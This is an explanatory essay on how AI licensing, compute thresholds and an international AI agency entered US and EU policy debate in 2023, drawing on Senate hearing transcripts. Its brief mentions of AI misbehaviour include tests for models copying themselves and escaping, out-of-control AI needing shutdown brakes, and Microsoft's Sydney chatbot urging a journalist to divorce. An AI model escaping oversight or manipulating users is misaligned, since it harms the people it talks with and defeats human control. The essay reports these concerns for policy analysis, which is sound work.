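# How AI Policy Options Widened in 2023 and How Much Expert Warnings Caused It

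## The proposals, the warnings and the rival explanations

During 2023 several governments took up ideas about artificial intelligence that specialists had until then discussed mostly among themselves. These included requiring developers to get a licence for their most capable models, imposing legal duties on training runs above a certain size, and creating an international agency for AI like the one for nuclear energy. By the end of the year the US Senate had held hearings on licensing, President Biden had signed an executive order that tied reporting duties to computing power, and 28 countries and the EU had endorsed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England.

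In the same months, some of the best-known researchers in the field warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. These warnings may have moved governments to act, and some people on both sides of the argument assume they did. Another possible explanation is ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI had released only in November 2022. Seeing a machine write fluent prose may have been enough by itself. Companies were also asking for regulation, and advocates already had proposals prepared.

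### AI policy at the end of 2022

US federal policy on AI then consisted largely of principles. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) carried a disclaimer that it was non-binding and did not "constitute U.S. government policy". The National Law Review reported that it contained five principles, including protection from unsafe systems and from discrimination by algorithms. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 earlier federal documents, from 2016 to 2020, and found that they discussed ethics often but seldom turned it into specific policy. Their concrete proposals were mostly for research money, data, skilled workers and a response to military rivals.

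The EU was further along. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, which sorted systems by use. It would impose heavy duties on software that screens job applicants, but almost none on a video game that used the same techniques. That scheme is a poor fit for a model that can do nearly anything, because the developer doesn't know what customers will do with it. The member states' governments had noticed this problem. On 6 December 2022 they agreed a version with a new title on AI usable for many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, far too recently to have inspired the drafting.

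That title was already disputed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had argued that general-purpose systems should meet the Act's requirements for high-risk uses. According to the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, cited by Akhil (2023) in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, large technology firms were lobbying hard to keep such systems out of the Act.

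### Three remedies

**Licensing** means a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. A licence is stronger than a duty to register or report because the regulator can refuse it. Requiring permission before training is stricter than requiring it before release, since an unreleased model can still leak or do harm inside the company that built it.

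**A compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which some legal duty applies, such as filing a report, running a safety test or obtaining a licence. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic step, and regulators count the total over a whole training run. Compute is a rough measure of a model's abilities, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, while the abilities show up only afterwards.

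**An international AI agency** would have some power over AI across borders. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Proposals range from a body that inspects data centres to one that mainly gathers evidence and sets standards, so it matters which kind a politician has in mind.

### The sequence of events

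| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Product |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model | Product |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter; press reports follow on 29 March | Warning |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google | Warning |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies at a Senate hearing; another hearing, with researchers, follows on 25 July | Government |
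| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Warning |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House | Government |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Government |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and endorse the Bletchley Declaration | Government |
| 8–9 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act | Government |

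### What the researchers asked for

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to oversee.

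The letter also made seven longer-term demands, which are less well remembered: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Certification comes close to a licence, but the list includes neither licensing by name nor an international agency. The compute threshold appeared two days after the first press reports, when the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute to define "more powerful than GPT-4".

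The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the possibility that humans could lose control of their civilization. Its references ranged from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which is about the present harms of language models. An official who later spoke of disinformation but never of extinction might therefore still have had the letter in mind.

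Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at Google DeepMind. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March. The institute gave the total as over 30,000 in its newsletter of 31 March, 27,565 in its own copy of the letter of 5 May, and 31,810 by August 2026. The letter had leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters had added false names, so the total probably fell because the institute removed them. Whatever the reason for the drop, the number of signatures is weak evidence.

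Hinton had not signed. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and on 1 May he announced that he had left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had no policy to propose. On 3 May, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said he wished he "had a nice, simple solution", and he called a halt to development rational but naive, given competition between Google and Microsoft and between the US and China. His departure could make a risk more credible, but it could hardly have been the source of a specific proposal such as licensing models.

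The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, deliberately left remedies out of its *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". A short sentence could unite people who disagreed about the exact danger and the remedy. The center also wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know that many others were worried and that the others knew it too.

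More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had drawn few names from those companies. Hendrycks described the new statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia had signed, and that no one from Meta's leadership had. Staff at the center had confirmed each signature by email or in person, which the pause letter's organisers had not managed at first.

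### Windows and agendas

People who credit the warnings often say the warnings "shifted the Overton window". Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, came up with the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the Center, the window is the set of policies that society accepts as legitimate at a given time, and politicians can safely support only those policies. The window can slide, so that old options drop out as new ones come in, or it can widen. On this account, politicians rarely move the window themselves, and it usually moves because social values slowly change.

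That makes 2023 hard to explain, because licensing went from specialist papers to a Senate hearing within months, and values don't change that fast. Perhaps few voters had any view on AI licensing, so politicians had little to lose by raising it. The date is also disputed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that extinction stayed mostly outside acceptable political speech until September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic drew over 100 million views and quick reactions from senators of both parties. His evidence mostly concerns reach and reaction rather than which policies a politician could safely back, so it doesn't rule out an earlier and quieter widening among officials.

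John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives a more detailed account of how an idea gets taken up. He described three streams that run more or less separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should solve. In the second, specialists draft and refine proposals, often with no particular crisis in view, and drop those that look unworkable or conflict with prevailing values. The third is politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting chance to join the three streams. Someone has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs. Later scholars added the "problem broker", who works to have a condition seen as a public problem but may offer no solution. Hinton closely fit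 this description in May 2023.

A focusing event, such as a disaster, draws attention to a problem but does not guarantee a policy window. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews work by Thomas Birkland showing that the effect depends on whether the public already cares, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because there had been no disaster. It showed what the technology could do but not what harm it would cause, which left others more room than usual to define that harm.

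Kingdon's scheme is weak here because almost any outcome can be retold in its terms. In *Alive and Kicking at 40*, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg warn colleagues against story-telling and confirmation bias. They also point to a testable core claim, that an agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are ready, and an entrepreneur pushes. All three conditions seem to have held in 2023, so the scheme alone can't show how much the warnings contributed. It does suggest looking for proposals that existed before the attention came.

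### Four effects that are easy to confuse

The claim that the warnings changed AI policy could mean any of four things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

- **AI reaches the agenda.** Officials give it time and hearings. This can happen with no thought of catastrophe, for instance in a hearing about chatbots and copyright.
- **Officials take particular risks seriously.** They start to speak of loss of control or engineered pandemics as well as bias and fraud.
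- **Officials consider particular remedies.** Licensing or an international agency turns up in bills, speeches and consultation papers.
- **Governments adopt something.** A rule or a joint declaration takes effect, and it may be a good deal weaker than what officials considered.

Each of these steps can occur without the next. People who signed the extinction statement acknowledged a risk without endorsing any remedy. Senators discussed licensing, but Congress passed no licensing law. Scholars in Kingdon's tradition now treat adoption as a separate process with its own window of opportunity, in which political leaders bargain for majorities and make concessions to opponents, so a letter that helped set the agenda in April might have had no influence on a legal text in October.

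Even if public attention puts AI on the agenda, it may not influence which risks policymakers focus on. In a 2024 study that Signé summarises, Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media led attention in Congress when it was about economics, but not when it was about ethics. If that held in 2023, excitement over ChatGPT could have brought AI to Congress's attention without explaining why some members began to ask about extinction.

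### Five possible causes and what each predicts

If expert warnings drove the shift, officials would have started talking about catastrophe after 29 March 2023, and done so much more after 1 May and 30 May. They would have used the experts' language, such as the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and cited Hinton or Bengio by name. The change would have been greatest where the researchers had access to officials.

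Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew policymakers' attention to AI, since ministers and senators, their voters and their children could all try the chatbot. If so, attention should have risen from December 2022, months before any open letter, and again in mid-March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Discussion should have focused on chatbots, disinformation, cheating and jobs. Attention should also have risen at about the same time in most countries with access to ChatGPT, whether or not people there had heard of the warnings.

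**Proposals and advocates already in place.** If this explanation is right, the remedies should appear in print before November 2022 and reach law with little change, even in their technical terms. They should do best where advocates already had staff and a draft to amend, as in Brussels. A small example comes from the week of the pause letter, when UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, called on governments to put its AI ethics framework into effect. The Future of Life Institute counted this as an early result of the letter. The letter may have prompted the call, but UNESCO's members had already adopted the framework in 2021.

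**Companies' interests.** Companies had at least two possible reasons to want regulation. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation that "levels the playing field", because since ChatGPT the less cautious firms had the advantage. A more cynical explanation is that the leading firms wanted rules that newcomers could not afford. If either is right, official proposals should come after the companies' own, use similar wording, and restrict future models more than products already on sale. Rules that would restrict companies immediately should meet resistance, as they did in the EU. Signé also cites work by Khanal and colleagues that describes big technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote one problem (how to regulate generative AI) over another (its ethics) as well as to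 lobby on the solution. Meta's absence from the extinction statement suggests, however, that the firms did not all want the same thing.

**Other events.** Many legislators felt they had acted too late on social media, and many in Washington saw AI as a contest with China. Both concerns were older than ChatGPT, so neither explains a sudden change in the spring of 2023, though either could have made officials readier to act once something else had caught their attention. If these concerns mattered, we would expect officials to compare AI explicitly with Facebook, and to stress national advantage more in the US than in Europe. Rivalry with China also gives a government a reason to avoid restricting its own companies, so it explains export controls or research money better than it explains licensing.

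### Why the causes are hard to pull apart

The warnings were partly reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pause letter's footnotes cite two papers, both about GPT-4, as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive". Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as saying "I have suddenly switched my views", and AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* attributed the change to large language models, GPT-4 in particular. The two products therefore probably influenced governments partly by alarming researchers. Rather than asking whether products or warnings changed policy, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of how different policy would have been if both products had appeared on the same dates and the researchers had kept quiet.

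Some of the same people and organisations are involved in more than one of the possible causes. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement both as experts of a sort and as heads of companies with a great deal at stake. They had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier that month, so an official who repeated their concerns might have got them from the statement, the meeting or the companies' lobbying. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying on the AI Act before it organised the pause letter. Even sincere warnings are hard to separate from lobbying, because an executive may honestly fear a catastrophe and also prefer the version of regulation that suits his firm.

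Dates are limited evidence of what influenced policy, because Hinton's departure, the White House meeting, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all fell within thirty days, and an executive order takes months to draft. An official can also start talking about extinction to justify a decision already made. Shared wording is stronger evidence when it is technical and unlikely to have arisen twice by chance. Comparisons between countries are more useful when the product reached both but the experts' warnings reached only one.

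Altman had backed licences for the most capable models in Senate testimony on 16 May, and in the week before the extinction statement he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA, as Roose reported. The statement therefore cannot have introduced either proposal, though it may have made officials more willing to listen to them.

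## What Senate records show about licensing

Lawyers had been drafting versions of AI licensing for years before Altman proposed it. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed that a federal agency certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, but a company that sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The maker of a certified system would face more limited claims. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went further and proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can be sold in the US. The new agency would sort algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, and keep the riskiest off the market until trials had shown that they worked safely.

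In Kingdon's terms, specialists already had a proposal before the warnings that was close to the one senators discussed in 2023, including the comparison with drugs. This does not explain why senators took an interest in it.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Thirteen senators came, four of them from outside the subcommittee. In the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), each of the three witnesses asks for something different.

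Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above some threshold of capabilities. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do as king or queen for a day, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape into the wild, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that it would be easiest to base the threshold on computing power, but that he would prefer to base it on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

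Altman's answer to Mazie Hirono of Hawaii is more useful for judging motives. She pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images didn't need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most things. Under that scheme, OpenAI might not have needed a licence for anything it was then selling.

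Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, wanted a Cabinet-level agency for AI. Companies would have to make a safety case to it, as drug makers do to the FDA, before releasing a system to 100 million people. The agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. Marcus may have taken the FDA comparison from Tutt or thought of it himself.

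Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, as in the EU's draft AI Act. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii objected that someone can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, Montgomery said, "I don't think so," though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later answered "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked if she could imagine a need for a nimble monitoring agency.

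The senators divided less by party than one might expect.

| Senator | Position on an agency in May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Graham (R) | Wanted an agency that issues licences and can revoke them, as for nuclear plants |
| Welch (D) | "We absolutely have to have an agency"; had introduced a bill for a digital commission in 2022 |
| Durbin (D) | Hoped for a US agency; doubted its reach over foreign developers |
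| Booker (D) | Favoured a tailored agency and enforceable safety rules |
| Coons (D) | Said existing regulators lacked money and powers |
| Hirono (D) | Agreed that AGI would need serious treatment; could not yet picture a licensing scheme |
| Blumenthal (D) | Open to one; warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without expertise |
| Hawley (R) | Said it might work; expected capture by industry and preferred lawsuits |
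| Kennedy (R) | Uncommitted; worried that Congress would regulate what it did not understand |

### What had prompted the senators

Hawley explained the timing most directly. "A year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing," he said, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal made the same point by opening with a recording in which software cloned his voice to read a speech written by ChatGPT. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked the chatbot for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had found that it had made up the address of a polling place. The senators or their staff had clearly used ChatGPT, and many of their questions came from using it. The subjects were elections, fraud, copyright, local news and jobs, much as the product explanation predicts.

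Social media was the other constant theme. At least six of the thirteen senators said Congress had acted too late on it and must not do so again. This regret was too old to explain when senators proposed regulating AI, but it helps explain what they proposed. Peter Welch had proposed a commission for digital platforms while still in the House, and he now wanted such a body to cover AI as well. Graham also argued for licensing on consumer protection grounds, without relying on the premise that AI might kill everyone. He began with a mother who could not sue a social media company after her child's suicide, listed the usual ways to protect buyers of a product (statutes, lawsuits and agencies), and noted that nobody may build a nuclear reactor without a licence.

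The expert warnings were known at the hearing, but discussion of them turned to jobs. Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Without mentioning extinction, Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

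The hearing took place seven weeks after press reports of the pause letter and two weeks after Hinton left Google. Blumenthal may have been offering his witness a polite way to sidestep an alarming quotation. A simpler reading is that the senator leading the work had not absorbed the idea of human extinction from AI. Kennedy came closest to discussing it when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, as a preamble to asking for practical reforms. Altman offered his tests for dangerous capabilities in response, but Kennedy went on to ask who would be qualified to run such a scheme. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had hardly discussed long-term risk.

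Hawley brought up the pause letter himself, describing its signatories as an eclectic group of about 1,000, from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk. That was close to the count in the first news reports, but Marcus, who had signed, corrected it to 27,000. Hawley asked all three witnesses whether they supported a pause. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, and preferred audits and safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause". Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Booker said "Nobody's pausing", and Blumenthal said the rest of the world wouldn't wait and that he'd be very worried about "sticking our head in the sand".

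Marcus agreed with Booker and said he had signed the letter to call attention to the problems. The letter did this, since a senator asked about it unprompted, but none of the senators who spoke about its main demand, a pause, supported it. That demand may have made licensing look moderate by comparison. The transcript contains only slight evidence for this, in Altman's offer of standards as the better alternative, and Graham and Welch seem to have reached their view for other reasons.

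The Future of Life Institute also sent a memorandum, dated 15 May, which Blumenthal entered in the record. The other nine submissions came from professional associations of engineers and computer scientists, the AI company Stability AI, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union and several advocacy groups, one of which supplied a report of well over a thousand pages. Entry in the record shows that an organisation could get a document to the chairman, but it is weak evidence that he read it. Altman's and Montgomery's companies had better access. Blumenthal mentioned that the two had met senators privately, and Booker recalled sitting down with Altman before the hearing.

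A product led at least one of the experts to warn the Senate. Marcus explained that he had stopped writing mainly about technical questions in mid-February, when Microsoft kept Sydney on the market after the chatbot had urged a journalist to get divorced.

### The hearing of 25 July

The same subcommittee met again ten weeks later, and the extinction statement came out between the two hearings. The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell. In the transcript, published as a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal's opening remarks are very different from those he made at the earlier hearing.

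Nobody had used the word "extinction" in May, but in July the chairman used it twice in his opening remarks. He spoke of "an existential threat" and said that many experts besides the three witnesses had mentioned it. He didn't name the Center for AI Safety, but he was most likely referring to its statement. He had also concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he listed a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk development among the rules on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. Later he asked about "superhuman AI" that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. He asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" to shut a system down, and whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents.

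Blumenthal said the agency should not only make rules but also invest in research on "countermeasures" against autonomous, out-of-control AI. Bengio's testimony asked for the same research as one of its three recommendations, and Blumenthal said he had read the witnesses' written statements beforehand. A senator worried only about chatbots and fraud would have had no reason to give a regulator this job. The match with Bengio's recommendation links this change to the researchers more closely than the dates do. It is about as good as evidence of expert influence gets in an official transcript, though the influence came through testimony and private reading as much as through open letters.

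The record also reflects mostly one senator, the chair. Five senators attended the hearing, on a day when many were still flying back to Washington, and four of them spoke. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid workers in Kenya who had screened violent text for OpenAI. Klobuchar asked about election fakes and telephone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and country music. Their questions would have fitted quite well into the May hearing. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the session focused "a surprising amount" on existential risk. Most of that discussion came from the witnesses and the chair.

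The choice of witnesses is another difficulty, because a committee that invites two researchers who work on loss of control will hear about it. The invitations may have been an effect of the warnings, since Bengio and Russell had both become prominent through the pause letter. Or the subcommittee may have wanted famous scientists after a hearing dominated by a chief executive. Blumenthal also cited the fears of people he had met in Connecticut, who had found the cloned voice in May frightening enough.

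The witnesses who explicitly backed licensing were academics, which complicates the idea that it was a company project. Bengio asked for licences, and Russell supported both licensing and a national agency. Amodei, the only company head present, asked for mandatory testing by third parties and government experts before any new model could go on sale. A test that a model must pass before release is close to a licence in practice. Amodei was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one should run the testing.

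Blumenthal had not changed his position on a pause. He said that some experts had written in favour of one, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because the industry was in a gold rush. He said this to two signatories of the letter, and neither argued. The Future of Life Institute's statement on the hearing, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), urged Congress to regulate immediately and offered five principles for oversight.

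### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley wrote up their conclusions in early September. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is about a page long, and licensing is the first of its five headings.

The opening clause would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or if their models are used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The first group is the kind Altman had in mind, except that the senators' licence would have applied to OpenAI at once, because GPT-4 was already on sale. The second group is defined by how models are used, which is closer to what IBM and the EU wanted.

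Under the clause's conditions, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The clause sets no numerical threshold and does not require the body to approve each model. It also does not specify whether a company needs its licence before it trains a model or only before it releases one. It uses "register" and "license" interchangeably, so it is unclear whether the body could refuse a company.

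The third clause would let the body audit companies that seek licences and cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps by letting state attorneys general, a job both senators had held, enforce the same rules. Another clause would have the body monitor the technology and its economic effects, including the effect on employment, which Blumenthal had described in May as his nightmare. The last clause would impose strict conflict-of-interest rules on staff to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and companies. Hawley had raised that worry in May, and his preferred answer, a right for injured people to sue, appears under the framework's second heading.

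The September framework does not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons, and it no longer includes research on countermeasures. In July, "safety brakes" meant a way to shut down a system that was spreading like a virus, but in September the term meant telling people that AI was making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. The warnings clearly affected what Blumenthal said in July, but they are hardly visible in what he and Hawley proposed six weeks later. Perhaps the senators thought a bill about deepfakes and children would win more votes. Hawley's priorities in July had been workers, children, consumers and national security, and the text reads like a compromise that he could sign.

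Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The licensing scheme did not become law, and several reasons are clear from public information. The framework was an outline without definitions, a budget or penalties, which were the hard part. The director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had also raised the possibility of licensing AI software in testimony to the House, and CSET pointed out that Congress would first have to define the key elements of such a regime. Hawley had predicted another obstacle in July, when he complained that the Senate talked constantly about large technology companies but never brought serious legislation to the floor.

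The Senate's leaders had a separate process. Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript* that the subcommittee's next hearing took place the day before the first of the "AI Insight Forums" hosted by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that included a request for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development but did not adopt a licensing regime. Senators had begun to consider licensing as a remedy, but it advanced no further.

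### How far companies steered the debate

Durbin said in May that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Some scholars think he should have been more suspicious of such requests.

In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh apply Kingdon's scheme to generative AI. They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event and argue that the largest companies used it to gain influence in every stream at once. In their account, the companies' control of data, computing power and expertise lets them define the problem and supply the proposals, while their money gives them political influence. The companies differ from Kingdon's ordinary policy entrepreneurs because they partly control the streams.

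Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of influence in all six hearings the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded the testimony in passages of about three lines and wrote memos on the shared ideas about AI that recurred. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve American values.

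Leach's best evidence is that claims changed as they passed from witnesses to senators. Altman told the May hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not do these things. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach also argues that the belief in inevitability closed off the idea of a pause. The record supports this, since Booker and Blumenthal dismissed a pause as impossible and spent little time on whether it would be good.

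The study's evidence is weaker on how much of this came from industry. Leach writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but her table lists 21 witnesses. Eight have the technology industry as their only label, and three more have it alongside another, including Bengio, whom most people would call an academic. Leach set out to find industry-dominated framings, and she doesn't report how often each idea appeared or compare these hearings with ones where companies were absent.

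She also leaves out licensing. She describes Altman and Blumenthal as unwilling to consider regulation that would limit the companies' power, although Altman had asked for a revocable licence and Blumenthal had endorsed a licensing regime. She quotes Altman's concern for smaller companies and open-source models as an appeal to American values, but in the transcript it is the first half of his answer to Ossoff about where to set a licensing threshold. The offer could be self-serving and still belong in the analysis.

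OpenAI's behaviour in Europe is better evidence about motive. Documents released by the European Commission, which Billy Perrigo reported on in Time in June 2023, showed that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves under the AI Act. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark. So OpenAI supported a licence for future models, for which Congress had not begun drafting a law, but resisted duties on current models in an EU law that was well advanced. Company interests would explain this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the danger lay in future models.

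The companies, however, wanted different things. IBM opposed licensing the technology in general. Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from an advocacy group that favoured licences for models like GPT-4, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the framework "a strong and positive step". NVIDIA, which sells the chips, sent its chief scientist, William Dally, to the September hearing, where Leach quotes him as saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". If companies steered the debate, they steered it in several directions, and the lack of a federal licence suited those who had wanted none. Khanal and colleagues could also fit that outcome into their account, which is a long-standing problem with Kingdon's account too.

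### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Senators and witnesses themselves raised most of the serious objections to licensing. Hawley thought agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Licensing adds to this problem because established companies gain when it keeps newcomers out. Marcus, who wanted an agency, gave the same warning, saying that rules could amount to a kind of greenwashing, with a burden so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Altman partly weakened his own case when Booker asked about concentration, because he saw a benefit in it as well as dangers, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

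Altman answered the concern about newcomers by pointing to the threshold, under which only the few companies at the leading edge would need a licence, not start-ups or researchers. This is reasonable as long as the threshold stays above what a small company can afford, but somebody has to keep adjusting it under pressure from the companies concerned. The framework's safeguards were rules on conflicts of interest, along with enforcement by people outside the agency. By July Blumenthal agreed with Hawley that private lawsuits were a good check on a captured regulator. *Oversight of AI*, a briefing on the framework by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned of a possible "spate" of lawsuits against companies. Marcus had a different doubt about relying on the courts, because a case can take ten years.

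A second objection concerns open models, whose developers publish the trained system for anyone to download and alter. These developers could not comply with a licence that required them to monitor use or recall a faulty model. Supporters of open models see this as a reason to reject licensing, because a rule meant for safety would in effect ban their way of working. Amodei thought the same fact was a reason for control. He told the July hearing that a company that runs its own model can change it or cut off a user who abuses it, but once the model is published "there's no ability to do that."

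Neither Amodei nor Bengio wanted to restrict open software in general. Amodei thought the risks from open models released so far were relatively limited, but he worried about the frontier models that would come two or three years later. Bengio, who had supported open source throughout his career, wanted governments to define which systems were dangerous and to have developers evaluate those systems before release. The disagreement therefore depends on how well governments define dangerous systems, and the senators did not offer a definition.

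Enforcement was another concern. Durbin worried about developers abroad, and Dally argued that anyone can send AI software anywhere at the press of a button. The usual reply is that training a leading model takes scarce chips and a lot of money. Bengio told the senators that very few companies could do it, and Altman pointed to US power over the chip supply. That argument works for new frontier models but does much less to address copies of existing ones, as Bengio acknowledged when he described how cheaply someone could adapt a published model to act as an internet troll.

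Amodei raised what looks like the hardest problem with licensing, though he presented it as a plea for research funding. An FDA for AI would need something like a clinical trial, but the science of testing AI was "in its infancy". Developers often could not find a model's bad behaviour until they had released it widely, and a licence should prevent that kind of release. Without better measurement, he said, licensing would be "a rubber stamp". He proposed tests that regulators could revise as they learned, and a power to recall models if the tests turned out to be wrong. Blumenthal's objection from May also still applied. An agency needs scientists who can argue with the companies' scientists, but the companies pay better.

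### Licensing after 2023

Former employees of AI companies testified at the last of the subcommittee's six hearings, in September 2024. Blumenthal was still talking about the gold rush, but by then he was using the warnings to criticize the people who had given them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that companies were "cutting corners" despite "those self-professed fears of Sam Altman and others".

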